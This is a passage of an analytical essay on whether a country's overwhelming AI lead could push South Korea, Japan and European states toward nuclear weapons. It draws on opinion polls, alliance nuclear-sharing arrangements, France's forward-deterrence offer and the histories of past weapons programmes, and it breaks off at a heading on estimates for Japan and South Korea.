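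Long preparation could shorten the delay between a shock and a weapons programme. North Korea had spent about thirty years acquiring reactors, training and expertise, partly for reasons that had little to do with war, before its protector deserted it. After a sudden shock, Japan might turn its latent capability into a weapons programme much faster than Pakistan's experience suggests.

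## Is the argument already being made in South Korea, Japan and Europe?

Nuclear weapons have become an ordinary subject of political debate in South Korea, and a less unusual one in Japan and parts of Europe. If fear of an AI leader were already making governments want nuclear weapons, these debates should show some sign of it, but as of late 2026 there is very little. The main arguments are about North Korea, China and Russia, and whether the United States would still fight for its allies.

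### South Korea: wide support and no programme

Gallup Korea asked 1,001 adults in late August 2026 whether South Korea should have nuclear weapons, and 65 percent said yes. Support was highest, at 78 percent, among voters of the conservative People Power Party (PPP), the main opposition. But 60 percent of the governing Democratic Party's voters also said yes, according to *65% of the Public Agree That We Should Go Nuclear Too* (Kim, 2026), an article on the Korean news site iNews24.

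Fear of imminent attack explains only part of this. In the same poll, 70 percent thought South Korea's forces were stronger than the North's, and only 39 percent thought the North might start a war. A 2022 poll by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs found that "threats other than North Korea" were among the main reasons for wanting a bomb. Asked to choose, 67 percent preferred a South Korean arsenal and 9 percent preferred American weapons based in the country (The Japan Times, 2022). Many South Koreans evidently want a weapon that no ally controls. They could one day want it as a hedge against an AI leader, though in 2022 most of them were probably thinking of China.

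Neither main party has turned this support into a weapons programme. President Lee Jae Myung's government still aims for a Korean peninsula without nuclear weapons. Officials say the threat of sanctions keeps them from building any, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *Poll: Over 60% of South Koreans Support Having Nuclear Weapons* (2026). The Korea Times' *PPP floor leader to seek ways to bolster nuclear deterrence* (2026) reported that the PPP's leader in parliament promised in September to look for ways to strengthen nuclear deterrence against the North. Some PPP politicians want a national arsenal, but much of the party's debate is about bringing back American tactical weapons or sharing control of them.

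The previous, conservative government spoke more loosely. President Yoon Suk-yeol said in 2023 that South Korea could quickly build its own nuclear weapons if the threat from North Korea grew, and his foreign minister said in February 2025 that the idea was "not off the table". Victor Cha and Kristi Govella collect such remarks in a Foreign Affairs article, reposted on QOSHE as *Why Japan and South Korea Won't Go Nuclear* (2026), but do not think the remarks amount to a plan.

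American behaviour in the summer of 2026 gave South Koreans new reasons to doubt the American guarantee. In July the proliferation scholar Vipin Narang, who had helped run the alliance's nuclear planning as a Pentagon official, told a military audience in Seoul that a South Korean bomb would bring long-term pain and risk. He recommended a stronger American guarantee instead. Three weeks later President Trump called North Korea "unthreatening and respectful" and ordered cuts to joint exercises with the South (Sohn and Lee 2026, *The Goldilocks Fallacy*). Gallup Korea began polling nine days after that and found 65 percent support for a South Korean bomb. This is no higher than other pollsters had found in earlier years, so the order does not seem to have caused a surge in support.

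### Enrichment and submarines

South Korea's more practical moves concern latency. It has 26 power reactors but no commercial plant for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel to extract plutonium, and its nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States restricts both activities. Seoul has long asked for looser restrictions, saying it needs secure fuel supplies and a way to deal with spent fuel. In November 2025 the United States agreed in a joint statement to support a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing. American officials held further talks on nuclear cooperation in Seoul in June 2026.

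Any such plants would serve civilian purposes under international inspection, but they would also remove the biggest technical difference between South Korea and Japan. This would matter even if the government that built the plants did not intend to make a bomb, because a later government would inherit them.

Nuclear-powered submarines are a less direct step. Trump and Lee agreed on the project in October 2025, and South Korea published its plan in May 2026. The submarines would carry conventional weapons and run on low-enriched uranium, and Seoul expects to build at least three. The defence ministry wants to launch the first in the mid-2030s and put it into service later that decade (Bahk, 2026, *Korea's nuclear-powered submarines could take on broader Indo-Pacific role*). The ministry has asked for 100 billion won (about $74 million) in next year's budget for early design and research,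 and has told the IAEA it wants to begin consultations.

Supporters want the submarines mainly to follow North Korean ones, and perhaps later to guard the sea lanes that carry South Korea's energy imports. A US Navy official has warned Seoul against buying them for prestige. *South Korea Could Build Nuclear Submarines, But It Shouldn’t* (2026) adds that experience with power stations and ordinary ships does not transfer easily to naval reactors. India had decades of experience with civilian reactors, yet its first nuclear submarine went on patrol more than 14 years after construction began.

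The submarines' effect on latency depends largely on who makes their fuel. Imported fuel would add little to South Korea's ability to build a weapon. A domestic enrichment plant would add a good deal, and the submarines would give Seoul another reason to ask for one. The submarines could eventually help an arsenal survive a first strike, but only if South Korea changed their mission and built warheads for them. They would arrive too late to help against an AI lead that became overwhelming in the early 2030s.

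### Japan: ample plutonium and a settled refusal

Since 1967 Japanese governments have followed three non-nuclear principles: not to possess nuclear weapons, not to produce them and not to let them into the country. Parliament adopted the principles as national policy in 1971, but no government has written them into law. *Japan and Nuclear Weapons* (Albessard, 2026) explains that the ruling Liberal Democrats avoided doing so to protect their policy of relying on American nuclear weapons. In 2023, 85 percent of the Japanese public wanted to keep American nuclear protection, and about two thirds supported disarmament.

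Fissile material is not Japan's main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon. Its civilian programme has produced about 45 tons of separated plutonium, of which roughly eight are in Japan. No other non-nuclear member of the NPT has a plutonium programme on this scale. The plutonium comes from spent power-reactor fuel, so the description "weapons-grade", which the Council on Foreign Relations quotes, is misleading.

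Some analysts see Japan's nuclear programme as a deliberate hedge, but Albessard thinks nobody can prove that a coordinated strategy exists. Japanese officials studied the nuclear option in 1968, 1970 and 1995, and each time concluded that the drawbacks outweighed the benefits. Obstacles today include a 1955 law that limits nuclear energy to peaceful uses, public opposition, possible sanctions and gaps in Japan's technical knowledge. Albessard also finds it inconceivable that China, North Korea and Russia would not notice a weapons programme and retaliate. On his account, Japan would be less safe while building a bomb, and this would be equally true if the danger came from an AI leader.

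Even so, the tone of official remarks has changed. In December 2025 an unnamed adviser to Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told reporters that Japan should have nuclear weapons. The remark caused an outcry, although some politicians, including the former defence minister Taro Kono, wanted a broader debate. In July 2026 the current defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, called for discussion of nuclear policy "without any taboo", according to *Japan's nuclear moves at odds with public opinion* (2026), a commentary from the Chinese state outlet China Military. The commentary contrasts his call with a Japanese poll in which 76 percent wanted to keep the three principles. China has an interest in portraying Japan as rearming, but the poll may still be accurate.

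Takaichi says the principles remain government policy. *In Seoul, a Search for Security Beyond Nuclear Deterrence* (Asagiri, 2026) reports that she has not said how they will appear in the three security documents her government plans to revise by the end of 2026. The third principle is the most likely to change. Weakening it would let American nuclear weapons into Japan, which would help preserve the alliance but fall far short of building a national bomb.

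Albessard lists three developments that could lead Japan to reconsider its refusal to build nuclear weapons: a worsening regional threat, growing American tolerance of allied arsenals, and a South Korean bomb. He does not include an AI lead, though it could contribute to the regional threat.

### What officials and experts say

In 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, surveyed "strategic elites" in South Korea and Japan (current and former officials, members of parliament, academics, think-tank experts and company executives). In the results, published in 2026, about 75 percent of the South Koreans and nearly 80 percent of the Japanese were against their own country acquiring nuclear weapons or were unsure, according to The Star's *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons* (2026). These figures do not show how many were undecided, the group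 a crisis would be most likely to sway.

South Korean supporters mainly wanted to be able to deal with North Korea, while Japanese supporters worried most that the United States would not stay committed. Neither reason involves AI, although the survey closed in October 2025, before much of the recent progress in the technology.

Although respondents opposed nuclear weapons, Cha and Govella, who led the survey, found that support could rise quickly in either South Korea or Japan if the other acquired them first. This might have a bigger effect than a cut in American troops. Govella (2026), in *Behind the Headlines*, names South Korean nuclear armament and a cut in American troops as the main things that could change Japanese minds. If this is right, a South Korean decision to acquire nuclear weapons could lead Japan to do the same.

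Albessard doubts that a South Korean bomb would lead Japan to build its own. The Soviet Union, China and North Korea all built arsenals near Japan without provoking a Japanese bomb, and he thinks a friendly democracy's weapons would be even less likely to do so. His argument is persuasive about threat, but a South Korean bomb might influence Japan in another way, by showing its politicians how heavily the United States and the rest of the world actually penalized an ally for going nuclear. If the penalties turned out to be light, one of the strongest arguments against a Japanese bomb would disappear.

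An earlier CSIS survey, of 175 South Koreans in 2024, shows more clearly how support for a bomb depends on American commitment. *Breaking Bad* (Cha 2026) reports that 34 percent favoured a bomb. A slim majority opposed it, but half of those opponents said they would change sides if the United States abandoned its commitments, according to NK News, which would have raised support to about 60 percent.

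Elite support then appears to have fallen, from 34 percent to 25 percent or less, while Trump returned to office and doubts about him grew. This may be partly because South Korea elected a progressive president in June 2025, which changed who counted as a current official. The fall is still a reason to be cautious about what people say they would do in a hypothetical crisis.

### What the polls can and cannot measure

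South Korean public support has been high for years, and elite support much lower.

| Survey | Respondents | In favour of a South Korean bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago Council, 2022 | Public | 71% |
| Chey Institute, 2024 | Public | Over 72% |
| Korea Economic Institute, August 2025 | Public | 68%, if the North's nuclear build-up continues |
| Gallup Korea, August 2026 | Public | 65% |
| CSIS, 2024 | Officials and experts | 34% |
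| CSIS, 2025 | Officials and experts | 25% at most |

A team led by Lauren Sukin of Oxford University also surveyed 27,250 people in 24 countries and regions, and found South Korean support at 69 percent. Edaily's *73% Support the Nuclear Taboo, Yet Accept Nuclear Retaliation* (2026) reports that more than seven in ten respondents overall said using nuclear weapons was taboo. These results are compatible, because a person can want a weapon for deterrence and be appalled at the thought of firing it. But an opponent might not believe a threat to use a weapon if its use is taboo.

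Most of these polls ask about the bomb without mentioning the consequences of getting one. In 2023 the Korea Institute for National Unification, a government research institute, asked South Koreans whether they would still want one if it brought economic sanctions or the end of the American alliance. Support dropped from about 60 percent to under 40 percent. Officials have to think about such consequences all the time, which may be why their support is closer to the lower figure.

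Reassurance can also lower support, though perhaps not for long. In one series of polls, South Korean support for nuclear weapons fell from 69.6 percent in 2022 to 58.5 percent in 2023, after the United States promised the country a larger role in nuclear planning. A year later it was back at 71.4 percent, according to Korea Daily's *Support for South Korea’s nuclear armament grows as confidence in U.S. waning*. The evidence suggests that roughly four in ten South Koreans firmly support a bomb and another two or three in ten can be talked out of it. This is a more modest reading than that of the Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul, which concluded from surveys in 2024 that the public wanted a bomb whatever the United States offered or threatened.

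American opinion also matters, since the United States would largely determine the consequences of building a bomb. The Korea Times' *Majority of Americans support S. Korea's nuclear-powered submarine project* (2026) reports that the Korea Economic Institute (KEI) and the polling company YouGov found in August 2026 that 58 percent of Americans supported the submarine project but 71 percent opposed a South Korean bomb. Americans had been closely divided on a bomb a year earlier, in a survey that tied the question to North Korea's continued build-up (KEI, 2026). The difference in wording may account for much of the change.

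The surveys described here show that many South Koreans would need little persuading that a bomb was a good idea, while most Japanese would need a great deal. None of the surveys asked about a country with an overwhelming lead in AI, so they don't measure how many voters would want a bomb in that case.

### Europe and the lesson of Ukraine

In Europe the threat is Russia, and the usual question is whether France and Britain could make up for a weaker American guarantee. Poland has come closest to debating a weapon of its own. Prime Minister Donald Tusk said in March 2025 that Poland would be safer with its own arsenal, but that the road to one would be very long. President Karol Nawrocki said in February 2026 that the country should start work on a nuclear capability, but did not make clear what kind. Poland has a motive to build a weapon, but it does not yet have a nuclear power station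 and will lack the means for the foreseeable future.

Germany has a uranium enrichment plant and a large engineering industry, but it renounced nuclear weapons in the NPT and in the 1990 treaty that allowed reunification. Chancellor Friedrich Merz has cited both commitments while seeking talks with France and Britain about nuclear protection. A German bomb still has few prominent advocates.

Sweden had a serious nuclear weapons programme until the 1960s. Some Nordic commentators and politicians have raised the idea of a joint deterrent, but no Nordic government has adopted it.

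The American threat to annex Greenland is the closest current parallel to the fear that a guarantor will coerce its own ally. Denmark responded by seeking support from other European countries and increasing its military presence in the Arctic, and did not start a nuclear weapons programme. This is a weak test, because Denmark has no nuclear industry and Trump later backed away from using force. But Denmark's response fits the third view, under which exposed states would try other methods first.

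European governments worry about depending on American technology, including AI. They generally treat this as a problem for industrial policy, to be solved with European data centres, software and companies. Discussions of this dependence are mostly separate from discussions of deterrence.

Advocates of national arsenals often mention Ukraine. When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 strategic warheads were on Ukrainian soil, along with many smaller ones. In December 1994 Ukraine agreed in Budapest to join the NPT as a non-nuclear state and to send the warheads to Russia. In return, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders and not to use force against it. Russia broke that promise in 2014 and again in 2022. Many politicians conclude that Ukraine would still have all its territory if it had kept nuclear weapons.

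Keeping the nuclear warheads it inherited might not have protected Ukraine from Russia. Moscow controlled the codes needed to launch the missiles, so Ukraine had no working deterrent. It would have had to take control of the warheads and maintain them while its economy was collapsing and both Russia and the United States were pressing it to give them up. Ukraine might have managed this, or Russia might have attacked much earlier. Germany and Japan have no warheads of their own and would have to start from the beginning.

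Ukraine is better evidence about whether security promises can be trusted. The Budapest memorandum gave it assurances but committed no country to fight for it, and Russia, which had signed the memorandum, later attacked. An AI leader that wanted other states to stay non-nuclear would probably offer them assurances too, such as lasting access to its models or a pledge never to use its lead against them. Governments that remember Budapest would want more than a written promise, but it is hard to say what stronger guarantee could exist once one side is far more powerful.

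### Fear of abandonment and fear of domination

Doubt about the United States, a leading AI power, is common to the debates in all three regions. Its allies there mostly fear that it will leave them alone with China, North Korea or Russia, which is the opposite of fearing American domination. Their doubt therefore doesn't show that they are already preparing for the danger of an American AI lead.

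The two fears lead to different policies. South Korea and Japan have responded to the first by asking for more consultation, more visible American weapons and shared submarine technology, all of which tie them more closely to Washington. If they feared American coercion, those ties would look like weaknesses, and they would also need intercontinental missiles to reach the United States. Washington might tolerate an arsenal with only regional range, but it seems much less likely to tolerate one aimed at the United States.

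Fears of abandonment and coercion overlap to some extent, because a president who uses tariffs and troop withdrawals to extract concessions gives allies reason for both. The Korea Economic Institute's 2025 survey found that nearly 77 percent of Japanese respondents opposed American tariffs on allies, but resentment of American economic pressure has not become a common argument for a Japanese bomb. An AI leader's demands might also begin with prices and market access, and they would have to become far more threatening to make that argument common.

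The present debates could still make a later hedge easier. An enrichment plant that South Korea built for reactor fuel, or long-range missiles it bought to deter North Korea, would still be available if its fears changed. Politicians who had spent years discussing a bomb in public would also find it easier to propose one.

### If China took the lead

A Chinese AI lead would fit existing fears much better, especially in Japan, whose national security strategy already calls China an unprecedented strategic challenge. Nobumasa Akiyama, a Japanese specialist on nuclear policy, estimates in USALI's *Talking Points* that China is adding about 100 warheads a year. Japanese planners worry that this arsenal will deter the United States from intervening in a regional war. If China also had better AI, they would have to ask whether the United States could win such a war if it did intervene. American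 promises to defend Japan could not fully remove that doubt, because it would be about what American forces were able to do.

*The Need for a Cost-Benefit Analysis for Nuclear Debate in Japan*, published by APLN, a network of Asia-Pacific security experts, compares the costs of a Japanese arsenal with the gap in deterrence it would fill. The costs would probably be greater unless the American alliance collapsed. But an arsenal takes so long to build that Japan might have to begin well before the gap became large, and it would need American approval. A fast Chinese AI lead would make this problem much worse, because it could open the gap without any formal break in the alliance and leave Japan less time to start building a bomb once it seemed worthwhile.

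South Korea's reaction is harder to predict. North Korea would remain its most immediate enemy, and a Chinese lead in AI would be most alarming if China shared the technology with North Korea. China is also South Korea's largest trading partner. CFR expects that Chinese pressure on South Korea over its nuclear ambitions could range from economic punishment to military escalation in nearby waters, and an AI lead would make China more capable of both. Some South Koreans would see this as the best reason yet to build a bomb. Others would prefer an accommodation with China, particularly if the United States seemed to be falling behind. Most South Koreans already support having nuclear weapons, but that support formed in response to North Korea, so it doesn't show which group would prevail.

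China is far from Germany, Poland and the Nordic countries and claims none of their territory, so a Chinese lead in AI would probably affect them indirectly. The United States might move more of its forces to Asia, and Russia might obtain Chinese AI for its armed forces. Either would deepen Poland's existing fears about Russia, and Warsaw could argue for nuclear weapons without mentioning AI.

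## Could shared or forward-deployed weapons replace an independent arsenal?

A government that doubts its protector can ask for a bigger part in the protector's nuclear plans instead of building a bomb. It might store the protector's weapons, supply aircraft to carry them, or join the meetings where officials plan their use. Any of these would probably be quicker than building an arsenal, and all would keep the government within the NPT. But the country that owns the weapons still decides whether to fire them, so the arrangement can only help against other countries.

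### How NATO nuclear sharing works

Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2023), in *Nuclear weapons sharing, 2023*, estimated that the United States kept about 100 nuclear bombs at six air bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. Britain now appears to be a sixth host, according to Ciobanu, McNeil and Toropin (2026), in *Poland and Lithuania confirm exploring a bigger role in nuclear deterrence*. In a war, the system would work roughly like this:

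1. The United States owns the bombs and controls the codes that unlock them. It stores them in vaults under the floors of aircraft shelters.
2. An American unit at each base guards and maintains them.
3. Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands supply aircraft and crews trained to deliver them.
4. NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, in which every ally except France has a seat, would have to approve a strike, and the American president would have to authorise it.
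5. The American unit would then hand the bombs to the host's air force, whose pilots would fly the mission.

A host can refuse to take part by keeping its pilots on the ground, but it cannot start a strike. The latest locks disable a bomb after too many wrong codes, so a government that overpowered the American guards would probably gain nothing it could use. Hosts cannot count on being consulted either. In guidelines agreed in 1962, the United States promised to consult its allies before using nuclear weapons, but only if there was time.

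American control used to be much looser. In 1960 a congressional committee found that some allies could have launched American weapons by themselves, especially those on aircraft kept ready for take-off. President John F. Kennedy temporarily halted new deployments, and the first electronic locks appeared in 1962. But the nuclear security expert Bruce Blair wrote that the code was eight zeros until 1977. A few hosts may therefore have had something close to a bomb of their own for some years. Kristensen and colleagues find that no ally has that much control in peacetime today.

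American and Soviet negotiators wrote the first two articles of the NPT together so that the treaty would permit NATO's nuclear sharing while denying West Germany control of nuclear weapons. Russia now accuses NATO of breaking those articles. NATO replies that the negotiators took its arrangements into account.

The system may soon grow. In June 2026 Poland and Lithuania confirmed that they were discussing a larger role, although Poland denied any plan to host weapons. In *FT article on expanding NATO nuclear sharing*, the newsletter writer walberque expects NATO to certify more allied aircraft before it adds storage sites. By his count, this could raise the number of allied F-35s available for nuclear missions from about 213 to between 600 and 650. It would also make the force harder to destroy, since at present Russia could eliminate every American nuclear weapon in Europe by hitting seven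 air bases.

### South Korea: consultation without weapons

Sohn and Lee separate three questions that people often conflate when they debate sharing: whether the owner has set weapons aside for a particular region, whether it keeps them there, and whether the ally would help to deliver them. Turkey, for example, stores American bombs, but no combat aircraft are permanently based beside them, and its own air force has at most a reserve role.

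South Korea hosted American nuclear weapons from 1958 until 1991, when President George H. W. Bush withdrew ground- and sea-based tactical weapons from around the world. Since then it has relied on American weapons based elsewhere. In April 2023 the two countries signed the Washington Declaration, which set up a Nuclear Consultative Group to discuss American nuclear policy and planning. An American missile submarine visited Busan soon after, the first such visit since 1981. Guidelines agreed in 2024 included South Korea in exercises and training for American nuclear operations but did not give it weapons to deliver.

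In the summer of 2026, news of a draft Pentagon strategy that would rely more on short-range nuclear weapons in regional wars revived talk of bringing American bombs back to South Korea. Yu Yong-weon, an opposition member of parliament, said this was unlikely because the bombs would have to be kept at air bases that North Korea could easily target (Bahk, 2026, *US unlikely to send tactical nuclear weapons back to Korean Peninsula*). Hong Min, of the Korea Institute for National Unification, thought the strategy might even weaken the case for basing such weapons in South Korea if it made them a more credible part of American protection.

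Vipin Narang also opposes both redeployment and NATO-style sharing. He prefers a nuclear cruise missile on American submarines, which is harder to find than a bomb at an air base and so safer from attack. But the missile would be less visible to South Korea, which would have no part in delivering it and so no cooperation to withhold.

### Russian weapons in Belarus

Belarus removed a ban on nuclear weapons from its constitution in February 2022. In March 2023, President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia would station nuclear weapons in Belarus, citing NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangements as a precedent. Belarusian crews trained for about two weeks, whereas NATO certification can take months or years. In June, Putin said the first warheads had arrived.

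Later that year, Kristensen and colleagues could not confirm that the warheads were in Belarus. The Belarusian president, Alexander Lukashenko, claimed a veto over their use, but the researchers thought Russia was extremely unlikely to let him launch one independently. The weapons may help deter a NATO attack, but they do nothing to protect Belarus from Russia, on which it already depends heavily.

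### The French offer

In a speech on 2 March 2026, President Macron offered France's allies a new arrangement, "forward deterrence", under which they could join French nuclear exercises, support French nuclear forces with conventional ones, and host French nuclear-capable aircraft for limited periods (Macron, 2026, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion*). He ruled out sharing the decision to use nuclear weapons, or the planning and execution of their use. He also refused to give a guarantee in the strict sense, arguing that a rigid promise would lower the nuclear threshold and leave opponents less uncertain.

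Ten countries had joined by October: Britain, Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium, Poland, Greece, Finland, Norway, Sweden and Denmark. Italy declined, and the three Baltic states are not taking part (Meduza, *France and 10 European countries plan to deploy nuclear-capable French jets*, 2026). In July a nuclear-capable Rafale jet stayed temporarily at Nörvenich, near Cologne (Höller, *Backed by France, Macron sees Germany as nuclear-deterrence ‘vanguard’ in Europe*, 2026).

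*La dissuasion nucléaire française à l'épreuve d'un nouvel ordre européen* (Fayet, 2026) reports that, according to French officials, even a deployment with nuclear weapons would be a temporary manoeuvre that involved no permanent storage and required no special buildings. That could make it much faster to arrange than a new American storage site, which needs formal agreements and the approval of Congress. Spreading aircraft across the continent would also help France by making them harder to destroy.

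France argues that its protection is more credible than Washington's because it shares a continent with the countries it would defend. But it has only about 290 warheads. The Center for Security Studies' *Europe's Changing Nuclear Landscape* (2026) concludes that the scheme's success depends on continued American protection through NATO. The scheme also needs lasting political support in France. Marine Le Pen's party leads the polls for the spring 2027 presidential election, and Paris has tried to design the scheme so that her party could accept it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *France works with European nations to increase strength as nuclear deterrent*. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, expects the project to take 10 to 15 years.

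Macron ordered more warheads, partly because rivals are improving their defences, and Fayet reports that France's defence minister has suggested production by about 2030. Macron did not mention AI, but France is already adjusting its arsenal to a danger that an AI lead would make worse.

The arrangements differ a good deal, but in every one the owner gives the order.

| Arrangement | Weapons on the ally's soil in peacetime? | Who would deliver them? | Who gives the order? |
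|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, NATO sharing | Yes | German pilots | American president |
| Turkey, storage | Yes | Mainly American pilots | American president |
| South Korea, consultation | No | American forces | American president |
| Poland, French forward deterrence | No | French pilots | French president |
| Belarus, Russian deployment | Yes, according to Russia | Belarusian or Russian forces | Russian president |

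### Do guarantees and deployments prevent proliferation?

Macron presented his offer partly as a way to discourage proliferation, since Europeans who feel safer have less reason to build their own weapons. Statistical research offers some support for this idea.

Dan Reiter's *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation* (2014) compared countries protected by an alliance, foreign troops, or foreign nuclear weapons on their territory. Countries that hosted nuclear weapons were less likely to seek their own, but the evidence that alliances or troops had this effect was weaker. Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber's *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2014) tracked whether countries explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons. It found that a guarantee from a nuclear power made proliferation significantly less likely. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether guarantees had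 this effect.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser's *Signaling Alliance Commitments* (2014) examines military challenges to protected countries, rather than bomb programmes, from 1950 to 2000. Countries with a formal defence pact with a nuclear power were less likely to be challenged, but stationing nuclear weapons on their territory brought no further measurable benefit. If this and Reiter's finding are both right, foreign nuclear weapons reassure the host more than they deter its enemies.

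Nuclear powers choose which countries to protect, and that choice could distort these comparisons in either direction. If they mostly protect allies in great danger, who would otherwise be the keenest to build a bomb, the figures understate how much protection helps. If they mostly station weapons with governments they already trust not to build one, the figures overstate it. Statisticians can adjust for a country's wealth or number of enemies, but they cannot easily measure its leaders' private intentions.

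The ally also chooses whether to take part in weapons sharing. France signed an agreement to use American weapons stored in West Germany but had left it by 1963, three years after its first nuclear test. A country like this may have rejected shared weapons because it wanted its own, but in a statistical table it looks as if it built its own because it lacked shared ones.

South Korea began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s because the United States was withdrawing troops, even though American nuclear weapons were still on its soil. It gave up the programme under American pressure and did not start another when the American weapons left in 1991. Seoul seems to have cared most about whether the United States would stay.

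The studies probably show that credible protection reduces proliferation, though not by how much. They are a poor guide to what would happen if one country had a large AI lead. In the years they cover, few protected countries outside the Soviet bloc feared their protector more than their enemies, and the protector was usually at least as strong as whoever threatened them.

### If the owner is the AI leader

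American bombs in Germany would not protect Germany from American demands. The United States could refuse to release them, or remove them as it did from South Korea. It could even threaten to remove them to press its demands, because if Germany still feared Russia, it would not want to lose the bombs.

French protection is the most interesting alternative. De Gaulle wanted a force that could deter abusive protectors as well as enemies. *La dissuasion nucléaire française*, published by the French Ministry of the Armed Forces, gives the range of France's submarine missiles as about 10,000 kilometres, enough to reach the United States from the eastern Atlantic. Macron explicitly included overseas territories in France's vital interests. Fayet links this partly to the challenge to Danish sovereignty over Greenland, and Denmark is now one of France's partners.

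Macron described the scheme as an addition to NATO's nuclear mission and said that France had developed it in full transparency with Washington, so there is little reason to read much more into it. France would also have to risk an attack on Paris to help Denmark or Germany resist a demand. Gallois doubted that the United States would take such a risk for France, and a German government could reasonably doubt France for the same reason. Britain would be even less useful if the United States were the leading AI power, because British submarines carry American-made missiles.

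A country could also turn to the AI leader's main rival. If the United States led, that might mean hosting Chinese or Russian weapons on terms like those Belarus has accepted. For Germany or Japan, this would probably mean guarding against possible American coercion by relying on a country whose coercion they already fear.

### If the protector falls behind

Shared weapons make more sense if a country other than the United States leads in AI. If China pulled ahead, a Japanese government might want American nuclear weapons in Japan, or at least a joint nuclear planning group like the one South Korea has with the United States. But it is unclear whether anyone would then still believe the American promise to defend Japan.

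Allies had a similar worry in October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and the United States appeared to be losing its technological lead. That December, American military chiefs proposed the stockpile system that became NATO's first formal nuclear arrangement. It reassured many allies, though not France. But the United States was not falling behind in nuclear forces and soon had far more long-range missiles than the Soviet Union, whereas a lead in AI might keep growing.

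If a protector fell behind in AI, it would probably lose the ability to deter attacks on its ally well before it lost the ability to deter attacks on itself. In the earlier example, retaliation that would cost the attacker $40 trillion deters it from seizing a $2 trillion prize only if the chance of retaliation is above 5 percent. Suppose China thinks American weapons have a 90 percent chance of surviving a first strike and reaching their targets, and that an American president has a 10 percent chance of ordering their use for Japan. The combined chance is 9 percent, which is enough to deter China. If China's AI lead cuts those chances to 60 and 7 percent, the combined chance falls to 4.2 percent, which is too low. But if the president were 80 percent likely to retaliate for an attack on the United States itself, the combined chance would still be 48 percent. These figures are invented, but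 the chance of retaliation for an ally starts much closer to the minimum needed for deterrence.

Moving bombs to Japan might make an American response more likely, since an attack on them would also kill Americans. But a few well-known air bases would be easy targets for a country with better sensors and missiles. Fuhrmann and Sechser's results also give little reason to expect the bombs to add much to the deterrence the alliance already provides.

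Reassuring an ally is also harder than deterring its enemy. Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary in the 1960s, later wrote that a 5 percent chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, but it took 95 percent to reassure the Europeans. If he was roughly right, Japan or South Korea might lose faith in a United States that lagged in AI and start work on a bomb while the American guarantee was still strong enough to deter China.

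## Could a state build a bomb before the AI lead became overwhelming?

A technically advanced country could probably build a first nuclear device in one to three years, which might be quick enough even on fairly short AI timelines. An arsenal able to survive an attack has taken countries far longer to build, and only a slow AI takeoff would leave time to build one from scratch.

### How long past programmes took

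In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, Hymans measured the length of 17 nuclear weapons programmes. He counted from a government's decision to pursue a bomb to its first successful test, or to its first usable weapon if it built one without a test. He left out countries that were only exploring the idea. These are his figures for nine countries that succeeded.

| Country | Decision | First test or weapon | Years |
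|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 |
| Britain | 1946 | 1952 | 6 |
| France | 1954 | 1960 | 6 |
| China | 1955 | 1964 | 9 |
| India | 1964 | 1974 | 10 |
| Pakistan | 1972 | 1990 (untested) | 18 |
| South Africa | 1974 | 1979 (untested) | 5 |
| North Korea | 1980 | 2009 | 29 |

Other sources give different figures, mostly because they use different start or end dates. Soviet scientists were already working on a bomb in 1943, which would make their programme six years long instead of four. Pakistan did not test until 1998, 26 years after Bhutto's decision. North Korea first tried to test in 2006, but Hymans counts that attempt as a failure and uses the date of the next test. India called its 1974 device a peaceful explosive and did not test declared weapons until 1998.

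The starting dates are even less certain. Radchenko doubts that Kim Il Sung had firmly committed himself to a bomb in the 1980s, so North Korea's 29 years may include a decade of fairly half-hearted work. Hymans warns that every such list is unreliable because governments hide their nuclear history, but he finds the same broad trend in the others.

### Why later programmes took longer

All seven programmes that began before 1970, including Israel's, produced a bomb, after about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began in 1970 or later have done so, and those three took about 17 years. Libya gave up after trying for 33 years.

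Experts had expected bombs to become easier to build as nuclear knowledge spread. Schelling predicted in 1976 that within 10 or 15 years even comparatively non-industrial countries would not find it difficult to make one. In the 1990s, most official American and Israeli estimates were that Iran would have a bomb by 2000. Officials later moved the date to 2005, then 2010, then 2015, and Iran still had no bomb in 2026.

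Hymans (2012), in *Botching the Bomb*, blames bad management for the failure of many nuclear weapons programmes. A programme needs many scientists and technicians to work carefully and cooperate for years, which they do best when politicians leave them alone. Most governments that started programmes after 1970 had weak civil services and leaders who bullied their experts. In 1987 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law asked the head of an Iraqi team how soon it could get its first uranium centrifuge running. The scientist thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so, and promised it in one. The son-in-law gave him 45 days, and an expensive part cracked on the first test run. Iraq spent ten years and $1 billion without making any weapons-grade uranium. Libya bought a full set of equipment on the black market, and inspectors later found much of it still in its packing crates.

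Hymans finds several other explanations for the slowdown too weak. The NPT became a serious obstacle only in the 1990s, some twenty years after the slowdown began. Money does not explain it either, because China built a bomb despite being very poor and going through a famine during the project, while oil-rich Iraq and Libya failed.

His explanation is plausible, but it depends on few cases. Without North Korea, the later average would fall from 17 years to under 12. South Korea abandoned its programme in the 1970s under American pressure, which had little to do with how well it managed its scientists.

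If Hymans is right, the slow programmes are a poor guide to how quickly Japan, Germany or South Korea could build a bomb today, since all three have the kind of professional civil service that he associates with quick success. Japan would also start with tons of separated fissile material. Of the 17 countries Hymans studied, only India had any readily available when it began. But he also thinks a programme needs committed scientists, and in a country where most people oppose nuclear weapons, many of the best might refuse to join.

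### Estimates for Japan and South Korea

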